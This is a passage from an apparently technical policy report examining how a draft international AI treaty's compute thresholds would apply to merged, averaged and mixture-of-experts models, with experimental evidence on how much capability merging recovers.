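A merge found by automated search does fit the definition, because a program that tries many mixtures of the parents and keeps the one that scores best is searching for better parameters. A selective model soup fits it too. But this makes little practical difference, because the per-run rule counts only the compute used in the search. A program testing each recipe for a 70-billion-weight model on a million tokens could try about 71,000 recipes before it reached 10^22 operations, the level at which a developer must report a run.

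The mention of hyperparameter searches matters more, because the draft counts all the separate trainings in a search as a single run, and a model soup usually begins with such a search. Suppose a developer fine-tunes fifty copies of a model with different settings, using 5 × 10^21 FLOP on each. Each training alone is too small to report, but the whole search uses 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which requires approval and also exceeds the draft's separate limit of 10^23 on post-training.

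An inspector could go further and argue that an ancestor, its branches and their planned average are all one "computational process". In the five-branch example, that process would use 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a clear violation. Scher and colleagues give this reading some support in the commentary, where they describe the thresholds as covering "the total operations used to train an AI". But the argument depends on a common plan. It is hard to call the whole thing one process if five companies each train a branch of the same public model and someone else averages the results.

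### Whether the branches are post-training

The draft defines pre-training as the run that first optimizes a model's parameters on large data sets, before any adaptation to a task or domain, and post-training as any run after that. In the example, the common ancestor took 4 × 10^23 FLOP of pre-training, which is lawful with approval. Each branch was then trained further on its own subject, which counts as adaptation to a domain. This took 5 × 10^23 FLOP per branch, five times the post-training limit, so on a literal reading all five branches are illegal and none can lawfully be merged.

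Scher and colleagues probably did not intend this. They explain in their commentary that the 10^23 limit is meant for models created before the agreement, although their definition gives those models only as an example. The literal reading is also odd, because a developer could lawfully use 9 × 10^23 FLOP on a single run with plenty of code mixed in from the start, but could not stop at 4 × 10^23 FLOP and use the rest on code.

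Even if a treaty adopted the literal reading, it would limit the size of each branch but not the number of branches. A developer could train an ancestor with 10^24 FLOP and then twenty branches with just under 10^23 each, nearly 3 × 10^24 in total. Each branch of a 70-billion-weight model would get about 240 billion tokens, a fifth of what it gets in the original example. Training each branch on less data makes merging less attractive, but the treaty would still not cap total compute.

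Read literally, the limit restricts assembled and upcycled networks more than averaged ones, because any training after assembly would count as post-training. A network that uses 70 billion weights per token could be trained on only about 240 billion tokens in one such run. The draft does not state whether a second run would get a new allowance, but it seems that it would, since the limit applies to "any post-training run".

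### Models that predate the agreement

The draft agreement counts any training on a model that predates it as post-training. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have openly released the weights of many of these models, so they think it is infeasible to stop people from using them, but feasible to stop large modifications by capping post-training.

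Such a cap cannot stop people from modifying models by averaging their weights. Suppose someone downloads two fine-tuned versions of Meta's largest Llama 3 model and averages their weights. The averaged model is new, so the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's permission to keep using older models may not cover it. But it doesn't need permission, because Article IV bans training runs above a certain size, and averaging involves no such run.

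The counting rules have the opposite problem here and prohibit too much. Under the count-once rule, the averaged Llama model inherits 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training, which is 38 times the limit. Under the summed-parent rule, its total is at least 76 times the limit. Yet both parents are still legal to run, and no one has done any large computation since the agreement began. Banning every such average would achieve little unless merging adds a great deal to what the parents can already do, and the ban would be nearly impossible to enforce.

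A treaty that leaves older models in use therefore needs a starting date for its count. It could ignore compute from before the agreement and add up whatever came after. The draft ignores the earlier compute but does not add up the later compute across branches. Fifty branches of an older model, each with just under 10^23 FLOP of post-training, would add nearly 5 × 10^24 FLOP of new training, or nearly five times what the draft allows for a whole new model. Applying the 10^23 limit to the branches' combined new compute would prevent this without affecting merges of models that already existed.

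### What the chip limits add

MIRI's draft supplements its definitions with controls on chips. Article V requires governments to move every cluster of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s into declared facilities that inspectors can monitor. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the draft's estimates, a cluster of that size needs about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24.

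Limiting the number of chips in an undeclared cluster limits its total compute, however the owner divides the work. Sixteen H100s can perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, whether the owner uses them to train one model or fifty branches. An inspector enforcing the chip limit doesn't need to know which models came from which, but would need to know this under any rule for counting a merged model's compute.

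Article V addresses the obvious workaround of spreading the chips over several sites. It forbids owners of small clusters to network them into a larger one or rotate chips between sites to defeat monitoring, and governments may not break up large clusters to escape the definition. Chips in different places also count as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together".

Merging requires much less contact than that. According to MIRI, a well-funded university lab has a cluster of about 16 H100s. A hundred such labs could each train one branch of a public model for a week, stop just short of 10^22 FLOP, and send their weights to someone who averages them. Together they would do nearly 10^24 FLOP of new training, and none would have to report a run or declare a cluster. If they exchanged weights more often, an inspector might say they were conducting a single distributed run,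 but one exchange at the end looks more like a hundred runs and a merge.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that outsiders can mostly detect facilities with 10,000 H100s or more if nobody is actively hiding them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. By the draft's figures, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in under twelve days. Someone with a hidden cluster of that size could break the limit without merging anything. The counting question therefore matters mostly for developers who want to stay within the law and who work in the open, where inspectors can see their runs.

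### What inspectors could catch

The best argument for regulating training runs is that merging is almost undetectable. Anyone with enough storage can average five 70-billion-weight models on an ordinary computer, and monitoring AI chips would not reveal it. But training one of the five branches in the example would occupy 1,000 H100s for nearly six days, which gives inspectors something to check.

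Under the draft, a developer must hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute before any run above 10^22 FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. *Article IV*, an alternative text on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is weaker on this point because a run counts as approved if the inspecting agency has not responded within 30 days. If an official overlooked the connection between two runs and did not respond, both would be approved.

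All six runs in the five-branch example are above 10^22, so inspectors would receive six reports. The code for each branch has to load the ancestor's weights, so the connection is easy to see if one developer does everything at one facility. The inspectors could in effect apply the count-once rule in advance by approving the first branch, which brings the total to 9 × 10^23, and refusing the second, which would bring it to 1.4 × 10^24.

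This would also affect a developer who wanted five separate specialist models and didn't plan to merge them. To keep all five, the developer would have to cut each branch from 5 × 10^23 FLOP to 1.2 × 10^23. If five companies in different countries had trained the branches, inspectors would need some shared register and a reason to compare the companies' reports. The draft authorizes inspectors to refuse but doesn't instruct them to check whether runs are related.

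Access to the models has the same weakness. The Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the agreement, can demand copies of a model during and after any run above 10^22, and can test the models from declared training. If it had the five branches, it could average them and test the result. There are only 26 ways to take an equal average of two or more of the five, but with fifty models on file there are about 10^15, so officials would again need to suspect in advance which models belonged together.

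Other provisions don't depend on anyone noticing a relationship, but they cover less. Runs above 10^22 may use only techniques on an approved list. If the Technical Body left checkpoint averaging off the list, inspectors could detect it by reading the code. But the list applies only during a run, and a developer can merge models after all the runs have ended. MIRI also expects monitored runs to be allowed methods that existed before the agreement, such as merging.

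Article VIII comes closest to addressing the problem. It restricts research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds in Article IV" and into decentralized training that would work outside monitored facilities. The article would probably cover new merging research aimed at evading the limit. It probably would not cover the use of a published merging recipe, since that is hardly research and developers had ordinary reasons for merging models long before anyone proposed a limit.

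Article I, the broadest provision, bars governments from permitting activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). The draft defines ASI as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Article I could cover a dangerous merged model without any counting rule, but someone would have to show how advanced the model was after it already existed, and MIRI chose compute limits to avoid waiting that long. The draft presumes that unauthorized development is aimed at superintelligence only if it also breaks the limits in Article IV, which a plain average does not.

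The draft's list of verification methods omits a measure that would catch a merged model more directly. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers letting monitored chips run only approved models. This is meant to stop capable models from doing banned research, but it would also block a merged model, because its weights wouldn't match those of any approved model. Inspectors wouldn't need to know which models had been merged. Scher warns that chips would need a reliable way to prove which model they were running, and that the nearest precedent, copy protection for digital media, has a poor record. The restriction also wouldn't cover small clusters, and a 70-billion-weight model runs comfortably on fewer than 16 H100s.

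Together, these powers would probably stop one developer from openly training five large branches in order to merge them. They would do much less about branches from unrelated developers, or about many small ones. The argument from visibility is a good reason to inspect runs, but not to judge each one alone. Inspectors who already see every run above 10^22 could add up the compute of related runs if the treaty required it. Under the draft, the Technical Body could make that change without a formal amendment by revising the definition of a training run, unless the United States or China vetoed it.

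### Other treaty proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements and find that four set a limit in FLOP. MIRI's limit of 10^24 is the lowest, and the other three forbid training above 10^25 or 10^27. Only MIRI's proposal has a separate figure for post-training. The gap left by merging is more serious under a higher limit, since ten branches that each comply with a limit of 10^27 could together contain nearly 10^28 FLOP of training.

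Some proposals focus more on where training happens. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China would count each other's chips and allow training runs only in audited clusters. This would help with the hundred university labs, because they would have to train every branch under audit. It would not settle whether auditors should add up the branches' training compute, and the averaging could still happen anywhere.

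*A Narrow Path*, a proposal by Miotti and colleagues, has a provision that fits merging better. As Koopmanschap and Barten summarize it, a developer would need a license for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, with no minimum amount of compute. A merge that produced a stronger model would need a license even if it took a second on a laptop. But a developer often can't tell whether a merge will increase capabilities until the model exists and someone has tested it. Finding out then may be acceptable for a license to deploy the model, but it is too late to prevent the model from being made.

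## How much capability weight averaging recovers

The count-once rule puts the five-branch model at 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the largest-parent rule puts it at 9 × 10^23. The higher figure reflects capability fairly only if averaging keeps most of what the five branches learned. If averaging keeps little, the merged model may be no better than one of its parents, and a treaty that banned it would then ban a level of capability the developer already had.

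Experiments show that weight averaging can preserve much of the branches' capability when they were fine-tuned only briefly. There is much less evidence for branches like those in the example, which did more than half of their training after splitting from their common ancestor.

### How parents' changes combine

If θ stands for the full list of a model's weights, a weighted mean of n parents is:

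θ_merged = α_1 θ_1 + α_2 θ_2 + … + α_n θ_n

The α's are the shares given to each parent and add up to 1. In a plain average, each share is 1/n.

Another method, task arithmetic, starts from the common ancestor and adds the changes that each branch made to it:

θ_merged = θ_ancestor + λ × [(θ_1 − θ_ancestor) + … + (θ_n − θ_ancestor)]

Each difference in the brackets is a task vector, and the developer chooses the scaling factor λ by testing a few values. Setting λ to 1/n gives the plain average, so averaging five branches keeps only a fifth of any change that a single branch made. A larger λ keeps more of that change, but may push a weight too far where several branches changed it in the same direction.

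Suppose two branches both raise one weight but move another in opposite directions:

| | Ancestor | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Plain average | Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | TIES, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Second weight | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

Both branches changed the first weight in the same direction, by +0.08 and +0.06, so the average keeps a change of +0.07. Their changes to the second weight, +0.08 and −0.06, nearly cancel, which researchers call interference. The merged model's second weight ends up close to the ancestor's, and the model loses what both branches had learned there.

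TIES reduces interference in three steps. It first discards the smallest changes in each branch, which are mostly noise. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and averages only those with the same sign as the total. On the second weight the total is +0.02, so TIES keeps the first branch's change and drops the second's. This preserves more of the first branch's skill but less of the second's.

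DARE randomly discards some of each branch's changes and scales up the rest to compensate. If it drops 80% of the changes, it multiplies the remaining ones by five, which keeps the expected total the same. Because each branch loses different changes, fewer of them overlap. Developers often apply DARE before TIES.

It may seem odd that adding up separately learned changes works at all. The Gladia research group's overview of merging (2025) explains it with a simple case. If each branch takes a single training step from the ancestor, using all its data at once, adding the branches' changes gives exactly the same result as one step on all the data together. After more steps the match is only approximate, because each branch computes its next change from weights that the other branches don't share. This is a reason to expect merging to work well after short training and less well after long training.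 (Even the short case needs a common ancestor, since averaging models that started from different random weights usually ruins them.)

### Short fine-tuning, up to 64 billion weights

In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) tested merging on Google's PaLM-2 models with 1, 8, 24 and 64 billion weights. They used two versions of each size, one only pre-trained and one also trained to follow instructions. From each version they fine-tuned eight branches, each on one kind of task, such as summarizing text or classifying its sentiment. They then merged two, four, six or eight branches by plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, and DARE with TIES. They repeated each setting with three random selections of branches, for a total of 384 merges. They also jointly trained a single multitask model on a mixture of the same tasks.

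On the tasks the branches had trained on, a score of 1 means that the merged model did as well as the branch that specialized in the task. On four kinds of unseen tasks, 1 means that it did as well as the starting model. These are the results for plain averages of eight branches:

| Starting model | Trained tasks: merged | Trained tasks: joint | Unseen tasks: merged | Unseen tasks: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
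| 1 billion, instruction-tuned | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 8 billion, instruction-tuned | 0.85 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| 24 billion, instruction-tuned | 0.77 | 0.98 | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| 64 billion, instruction-tuned | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 64 billion, pre-training only | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.25 | 1.72 |

The strongest result came from the 64-billion-weight instruction-tuned model, where one merged set of weights kept 93% of the performance of eight specialists and did better on unseen tasks than the jointly trained model. All four merging methods scored 0.93 on the trained tasks, so the simplest one was enough at this size. At 24 billion weights, the choice of method still mattered, with task arithmetic scoring 0.92 and plain averaging 0.77.

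In Yadav and colleagues' results, merged models generalized better than jointly trained ones only at 64 billion weights and after instruction tuning, though the paper concludes more broadly that large merged models often do. At 24 billion weights, the best merge tied with joint training. In every other case merging did worse, sometimes by a wide margin.

The gap between the last two rows of the table matters most for a treaty. The instruction-tuned model trained for up to 60,000 extra steps on a broad collection of tasks before branching, and each branch then trained for about 2,000. The branches probably merged well partly because they had little left to learn and so stayed close to their ancestor. Without those extra steps, the branches of an equally large model lost a third of their specialist performance when averaged. The five branches in the treaty example train for much longer after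 the split, so they would diverge far more than the branches in either row.

### How the gain shrinks as branches are added

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, looked for a formula that predicts how good a merged model will be. They took Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights and fine-tuned nine branches from each: five in areas of mathematics, three in sciences and one in computer code. They merged every possible combination of branches, or a sample of combinations for the larger models, which produced 10,866 merged models. Their measure was loss, the model's average error when predicting the next token of text it has not seen. This formula fits the results closely:

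L = L* + B × N^(−β) + A × N^(−γ) / (k + b)

L is the expected loss, N the number of weights in billions and k the number of branches. The other letters are constants that Wang and colleagues fitted separately for each subject and merging method. A and B here are not amounts of compute. The first two terms form a floor that depends only on model size. Merging can reduce only the last term.

For plain averages tested on biology, L* is 0.639, B is 0.620, β is 0.372, A is 0.159, b is 0.023 and γ is practically zero. For a model of 32 billion weights, the floor is therefore 0.639 + 0.620 × 32^(−0.372), or 0.809, and the remaining term is 0.159 / (k + 0.023):

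| Branches merged | Loss | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.965 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.888 | 49% |
| 3 | 0.862 | 66% |
| 5 | 0.841 | 80% |
| 9 | 0.827 | 89% |
| 100 | 0.811 | 99% |
| No limit | 0.809 | 100% |

The row for 100 branches is an extrapolation far beyond the data, though a smaller test with up to 16 branches showed the same flattening. In the measured results across subjects and model sizes, five branches typically brought 85% of the improvement that all nine did, and six brought 90%.

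Adding branches cannot bring the loss below the floor. By the formula, a 7-billion-weight model merged from unlimited branches would have a loss of 0.939 on biology, which is higher than that of a 32-billion-weight model merged from two. Wang and colleagues show why with a short derivation. As the number of branches grows, the merged model approaches a limit, which is the ancestor plus the average of all the changes such branches make. Each extra branch brings the merged model closer to this limit by a smaller amount, but doesn't improve the limit itself.

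The twenty-branch version of the treaty example looks less alarming because later branches are predicted to add less. For a 72-billion-weight model, increasing the number of branches from one to five lowers the predicted loss by 0.124, and increasing it from five to twenty lowers the loss by another 0.024. On average, each of the last fifteen branches contributes about a twentieth as much as each of the first four additions. The count-once rule, however, adds the same amount to the total for every branch. If long branches behave like short ones, the count would overrate merges more as the number of branches grows.

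That condition is far from certain, because the formula has no term for how long the branches trained. Every branch had the same light fine-tuning of two passes over its data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a larger training budget would change both the floor and the gain from merging. Their law predicts how much a developer gains by adding branches, but anyone setting a compute limit also needs to know how much training each branch longer would add.

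### Average parent, best parent and joint training

A claim that merging "improves" a model can refer to any of three comparisons. The easiest baseline to beat is the average parent. In the biology example, the loss given for one branch is the average over all nine branches, only one of which was trained on biology. A merge that includes the biology branch is almost certain to beat that average.

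A harder comparison is with the best parent on each test. Wang and colleagues also merged five branches of a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights, using task arithmetic. The branches specialized in mathematics, code, multilingual text, safety and following instructions. Their scores on four standard tests show how much the choice of comparison matters:

| Test | Average parent | Best parent | Merged model |
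|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 36.9% | 83.5% | 67.9% |
| Writing code (HumanEval+) | 29.6% | 54.3% | 42.1% |
| Short programs (MBPP+) | 48.1% | 55.8% | 56.9% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 48.5% | 54.0% | 52.8% |

The merged model beats the average parent on all four tests, including by 31 points on school mathematics. It beats the best parent on only one test, by about a point. On school mathematics, it scores nearly 16 points lower than a model the developer already had.

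A merged model that comes second on every test may be more useful than any of its specialist parents, because the best parent usually differs from test to test. The largest-parent rule could therefore understate a merged model's usefulness even if the model never beat its best parent on any test.

Some merged models beat every parent overall. In *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them*, Khalifa, Tan and colleagues (2024) took 16 models, each with 104 billion weights, that Cohere had produced while developing a single product. Half came from supervised fine-tuning and half from a later stage that trains on people's preferences between answers. Many were good at one task, such as writing code, but poor at another, such as following instructions, and a developer would normally discard most of them. A search program tried 50 weighted averages of the models and kept the one with the best average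 score on two chosen tests.

For three such pairs of tests, the merged model scored between 2.1 and 3.9 points above the best single model. Part of that gain may come from tuning the shares on the same tests used to score it. But a plain average of all 16 models, which involved no tuning, still beat the best single model by 0.9 to 2.2 points. The best merges gave some weight to almost every model, including, for one pair, a code specialist that got every question wrong on one of the two tests.

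These results weaken the case for the largest-parent rule, at least for averages. They also mean a developer can recover some value from failed experiments. The search took about 10% of the compute needed to post-train one model, so it would add little to a count of new computation. But the gain is a few points from 16 post-training runs, and Khalifa and colleagues didn't compare it with the gain from one longer run using the same total compute.

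Only the third comparison, with joint training at equal total compute, is relevant to the count-once rule. The rule overrates any merged model that performs worse than a model trained jointly with the same total compute.

None of these studies clearly compares merging with joint training at equal total compute. Yadav and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both include jointly trained models, but neither reports giving the joint model as much compute as all the branches combined. Wang and colleagues say that merging approaches joint training for a negligible number of GPU-hours. Their figure of 1.14 GPU-hours, for averaging nine branches at all seven model sizes, excludes the compute used to train the branches.

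### What happens when branches train for longer

The closest evidence on longer training comes from Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*. They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 models of 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights on five subjects and saved each branch at eight points, ranging from a quarter to five times the amount of training that gave the branch its lowest loss on held-out data. They then merged branches saved at the same point.

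Plain averaging did worse the longer the branches trained, losing 14 to 23 percentage points by the end. For the 4-billion-weight model, the merged score on school mathematics fell from 64.8% with the least-trained branches to 45.6% with branches trained to the usual stopping point and 20.3% with branches trained five times as long. Averaging five branches at the usual stopping point therefore left the model worse at mathematics than its ancestor, which scored 61.6% before any fine-tuning. The mathematics branch alone scored 78.0%.

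With TIES, by contrast, the score on the same test rose from 60.3% with the least-trained branches to a peak of 66.7% at three times the usual training. Kozodoi and colleagues think that long training adds many small or conflicting changes, which TIES removes and plain averaging keeps. However, *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), which used older and smaller models, found that longer training harmed merging across methods, including TIES and DARE. A developer whose branches were trained for a long time would therefore probably avoid plain averaging, but could not rely on a better merging method to fix the problem.

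Neither study closely matches the treaty example. Kozodoi and colleagues trained each branch repeatedly on 10,000 examples, so training longer mostly meant memorizing the same material. A branch with 1.2 trillion tokens of new text would keep learning useful things, which makes merging more attractive, but it would also be harder to merge because it would move much further from its ancestor.

Kozodoi and colleagues measured this second effect by checking how much the loss rises along the straight line between two branches' weights. The rise grew steadily with training but stayed moderate. They suggest it stayed moderate because they trained only small matrices added to the model, which limits how far a branch can move. That limit would not apply to a developer who trained all the weights on trillions of tokens.

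### Averaging within a pre-training run

Merging during pre-training involves far more compute, but usually combines checkpoints from one run instead of separate branches. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the released base model is an average of the last six checkpoints, spaced about 1.6 billion tokens apart, with more weight on later ones. This average performed better than any of the six. *Extra-Merge* (2026) instead takes an equal average as the standard method, based on evidence that it gives the lowest loss.

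Checkpoint averaging does not always help. In *MetaGPT* (2024), a plain average of eight Baichuan2-7B checkpoints scored 27.8 across five tests, below both the individual checkpoints' mean score (28.2) and the best checkpoint's score (29.3).

*Practical Guidelines for Model Merging in LLMs Pre-Training* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) found that averaging checkpoints gave consistent gains while the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was steady. The gains shrank sharply once the learning rate began to fall, as it usually does near the end of a run. The paper's explanation is that large steps make the weights jump around a good solution without settling, and averaging several checkpoints cancels some of the jumping. Smaller steps also reduce the jumping, so averaging helps less.

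Checkpoint averaging therefore refines what a single run has already learned, and we can infer little from it about merging branches that learned different things. Curci and colleagues also merged checkpoints across separate runs, which is closer to the treaty case, and found only modest improvements.

### An experiment that would settle the dispute

Someone could test the five-branch example directly at a thousandth of its compute. The ancestor model would have about 2.2 billion weights and be trained with 4 × 10^20 FLOP. Five branches would each train on different material with another 5 × 10^20 FLOP, bringing the total to 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP and roughly 220 billion tokens. They would then merge the branches by plain averaging, task arithmetic and TIES.

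For comparison, the experimenter would continue training the same ancestor on a mixture of all five branches' data until this single run had also used 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP. They would save the model at intervals and briefly train each saved copy with a falling learning rate, to measure how capability grows with compute in an ordinary run. The merged model's effective training compute would be the amount the single run needed to perform equally well.

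If the merged model matches a model trained in a single run with compute close to 2.9 × 10^21, merging recovers nearly all the capability and the count-once rule is accurate. If it matches only a single run close to 9 × 10^20, it is no more capable than one branch, and the largest-parent rule is the better measure. The scaled-down legal limit, 10^21, lies between the two. A merged model that matches a single run above that limit would be more capable than any model the developer could lawfully train in one run, even if merging wasted half the compute.

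The merged model and the comparison run share an ancestor, so together they would take about 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP. At MIRI's estimate of a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, they would cost a little over $5,000. One small test would not be enough, because the number of branches matters and Yadav and colleagues found that larger models merge better. But a government negotiating a treaty could afford to repeat the experiment with models ten or a hundred times as expensive, and with two to twenty branches, before deciding how to count them.

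## How much capability expert assembly and upcycling recover

Assembling branches as a mixture of experts avoids much of the interference that weight averaging causes, because the merged network keeps each branch's feed-forward layers intact. In several small-scale experiments, such networks did about as well as a model trained jointly with similar compute. These results count somewhat against the largest-parent rule, which Erben and colleagues recommend for these networks partly on the grounds that the networks mostly reuse abilities their parents already have.

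### Branch-Train-Merge

*Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) described the recipe that most later methods adapt. The developer trains a seed model on mixed text, copies it, and trains each copy on one domain, such as legal or scientific text. The copies exchange nothing while they train. Afterward, the developer can run several of them on the same text and average their predictions, favoring the models whose domains best match the text, or average their weights into a single model.

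They tested eight branches against a single model that had trained on all eight domains with the same total compute. Half of the branches' budget went into the common ancestor. They measured perplexity, for which lower is better: a perplexity of 14 means the model is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely ones. These are the results for models of 1.3 billion weights:

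| Model | Eight training domains | Eight new domains | All sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, joint training | 14.2 | 18.4 | 16.3 |
| Ensemble of eight branches | 13.0 | 16.3 | 14.6 |
| Ensemble, branches with no shared training | 13.3 | 17.8 | 15.6 |
| Ensemble, branches trained on random data splits | 17.4 | 20.4 | 18.9 |

The ensemble beat the jointly trained model only when each branch had its own subject. When the same text was divided at random, the ensemble did clearly worse than the single model. Li and colleagues suspect that branches trained on random samples make similar errors, so combining their predictions corrects little. A developer therefore cannot expect to recover the capability of a forbidden run by splitting its data into five arbitrary parts. The data has to divide into distinct subjects, as it does in the five-branch treaty example.

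Averaging the weights of the same branches worked less well. An equal average scored 18.0 on the training domains, far behind joint training. A weighted average reached 13.4, but its shares were chosen separately for each domain, so the developer would need a different merged model for each kind of text.

The ensembles did best when 40–60% of the compute went into the ancestor, though 10% was enough for strong gains. In the treaty example, the ancestor gets 14%. Averaging depended much more on shared training. It worked best when the ancestor got 60–70% of the compute, and with no shared training the averaged model's perplexity was in the thousands.

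In a larger test, an ensemble of 64 branches matched a jointly trained model of 1.3 billion weights after 2,565 GPU-hours, while the joint model took 6,144. The saving in FLOP was probably smaller, because chips that train separate branches spend less time waiting for each other and so do more operations per hour.

An ensemble takes more compute to run than a single model, but Li and colleagues found that running only the eight most relevant of 64 branches performed almost as well as running all of them.

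### Branch-Train-MiX

An ensemble can't be fine-tuned as a single model, which limits its use. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, solved this by combining the branches into one network. They made three copies of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights and trained one on 201 billion tokens of mathematics, one on 210 billion of code and one on 42 billion of Wikipedia. They then gave each layer of the combined network four experts, one from each branch and one from the original Llama 2, and averaged all other weights, including the attention layers.

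At this point the router was untrained and the averaged layers did not quite suit any of the experts. Sukhbaatar and colleagues therefore trained the whole network on another 80 billion tokens from all the subjects. The router learned to send each token to two of the four experts. They added a term to the loss to push it to use the experts evenly, because otherwise it sent almost no tokens to the code expert.

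| Model | Tokens after the ancestor | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Common ancestor (Llama 2) | 0 | 40.7 |
| Ensemble of the branches | 453 billion | 43.4 |
| Dense model, joint training | 533 billion | 44.5 |
| Upcycled network, joint training | 252 billion | 47.3 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 533 billion | 47.9 |

The merged network kept about 90% of the specialist's gain over the ancestor in each subject. On mathematics, the specialist branch averaged 29.2, the merged network 27.4 and the ancestor 8.6. On code, the averages were 36.0 for the specialist branch, 34.0 for the merged network and 16.8 for the ancestor.

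The upcycled network is the fairest comparison, because it has the same structure but was trained jointly from the start. However, Sukhbaatar and colleagues matched the two by GPU time, and a treaty would count FLOP. By the formula for training compute, Branch-Train-MiX used about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP after the ancestor, and the upcycled network used only about 1.7 × 10^22. Branch-Train-MiX scored 0.6 points higher with 40% more FLOP, which is closer to a tie than to a win. The dense model used 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly as much as Branch-Train-MiX, and scored 3.4 points lower. Much of the benefit over ordinary joint training therefore seems to come from the mixture-of-experts design rather than from training the branches separately.

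Training the ancestor, Llama 2, on 2 trillion tokens took 77% of the total compute. The branches took 18% and the final stage 5%. Of the compute used after the ancestor was trained, 77% went into the branches and 23% into the final stage.

The final stage also seems to add little knowledge. In a shorter test, Sukhbaatar and colleagues froze the experts and trained only the router and the other layers, and the average score stayed at 34.7. The experts apparently already had the skills, and the final stage trained the network to use each one at the right time.

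Later work narrowed the advantage of separate branches and then partly restored it. *DivMoE* (Lou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of network built from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights, giving each the same 500 billion tokens of joint training. Branch-Train-MiX averaged 50.8 on eleven tests, against 45.1 for the original form of upcycling. But a newer form of upcycling, which cuts the parent's feed-forward layers into smaller experts, scored 50.5 without separate branches.

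Lou and colleagues' own method, DivMoE, scored 54.3. It slices each of four specialist branches into two small experts per layer and forces the router to choose experts from different branches for every token. When they made small experts from a single parent with another method, which resets some of the weights at random, the score was only 21.8. Diversity among the parents can therefore matter a great deal, but in this experiment each branch trained on only 10 billion tokens before assembly, and most of the training happened in the joint stage.

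### FlexOlmo and assembly with little further training

A joint final stage requires one developer to hold all the data. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute, wanted to avoid that, so that hospitals, publishers and others could contribute to a model without handing over their files. The result was FlexOlmo, which Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built in the following way:

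1. The institute trains a public model of 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens and gives it to every data owner.
2. Each owner builds a small network with two experts per layer, both copied from the public model. The owner freezes one expert and the attention layers, and trains the other expert on 50 billion tokens of private data.
3. During this training, the owner also learns one row of the router, which indicates when to use the new expert.
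4. The institute collects the experts and stacks their router rows. The network then works without further training, though an optional 5 billion tokens of public text improve the router.

The experts fit together because each owner's expert learns to work alongside the same frozen public model, and so, indirectly, alongside the others. Without this step, the score of a four-expert version fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

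With the optional router training, the four-expert version of FlexOlmo scored 47.8, against 36.9 for the public model and 39.6 for an equal average of branches. Shi and colleagues also upcycled the public model and trained it jointly on all the data, and this network scored 46.3 with the same FLOP and 51.5 with twice as many. Linear interpolation between those two results suggests that, to match FlexOlmo's score, joint training would need about 1.3 times the compute FlexOlmo used after the public model was trained. This is a crude estimate from two points, but it doesn't support counting compute spent on merged experts as worth less than compute spent on joint training.

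They also tried the recipe on a stronger ancestor, an OLMo 2 model trained on 4 trillion tokens. The network assembled from three experts, for general text, mathematics and code, averaged 52.8. The released OLMo 2, which was trained further from the same ancestor with equal compute, averaged 49.8. However, the assembled network had the advantage of using 2.5 times as much compute to run, which doesn't count toward a training limit.

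The full FlexOlmo, a merged network with eight experts and 37 billion weights in total, sometimes did better than every parent. It scored 70.8 on a group of nine multiple-choice tests, where the highest parent score was the public model's 68.7. The gain is small, but it suggests that assembly can do more than reuse what the parents can already do.

Freezing the attention layers works less well for post-training, where a model has to learn new behavior as well as new facts. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a successor, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route). BAR trains experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, and unfreezes more of the shared layers at each stage. After assembly, it averages the shared layers that diverged and trains only the router, on 5% of the fine-tuning data.

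The mathematics and code experts also went through mid-training, a stage of continued pre-training on large specialized data sets. It had a dramatic effect on weight averaging:

| Model | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Common ancestor | 31.3 |
| Weight averaging, with mid-training | 6.5 |
| Weight averaging, without mid-training | 36.9 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, with only the router trained | 46.7 |
| Joint retraining, without mid-training | 47.8 |
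| BAR | 49.1 |
| Joint retraining, with mid-training | 50.5 |

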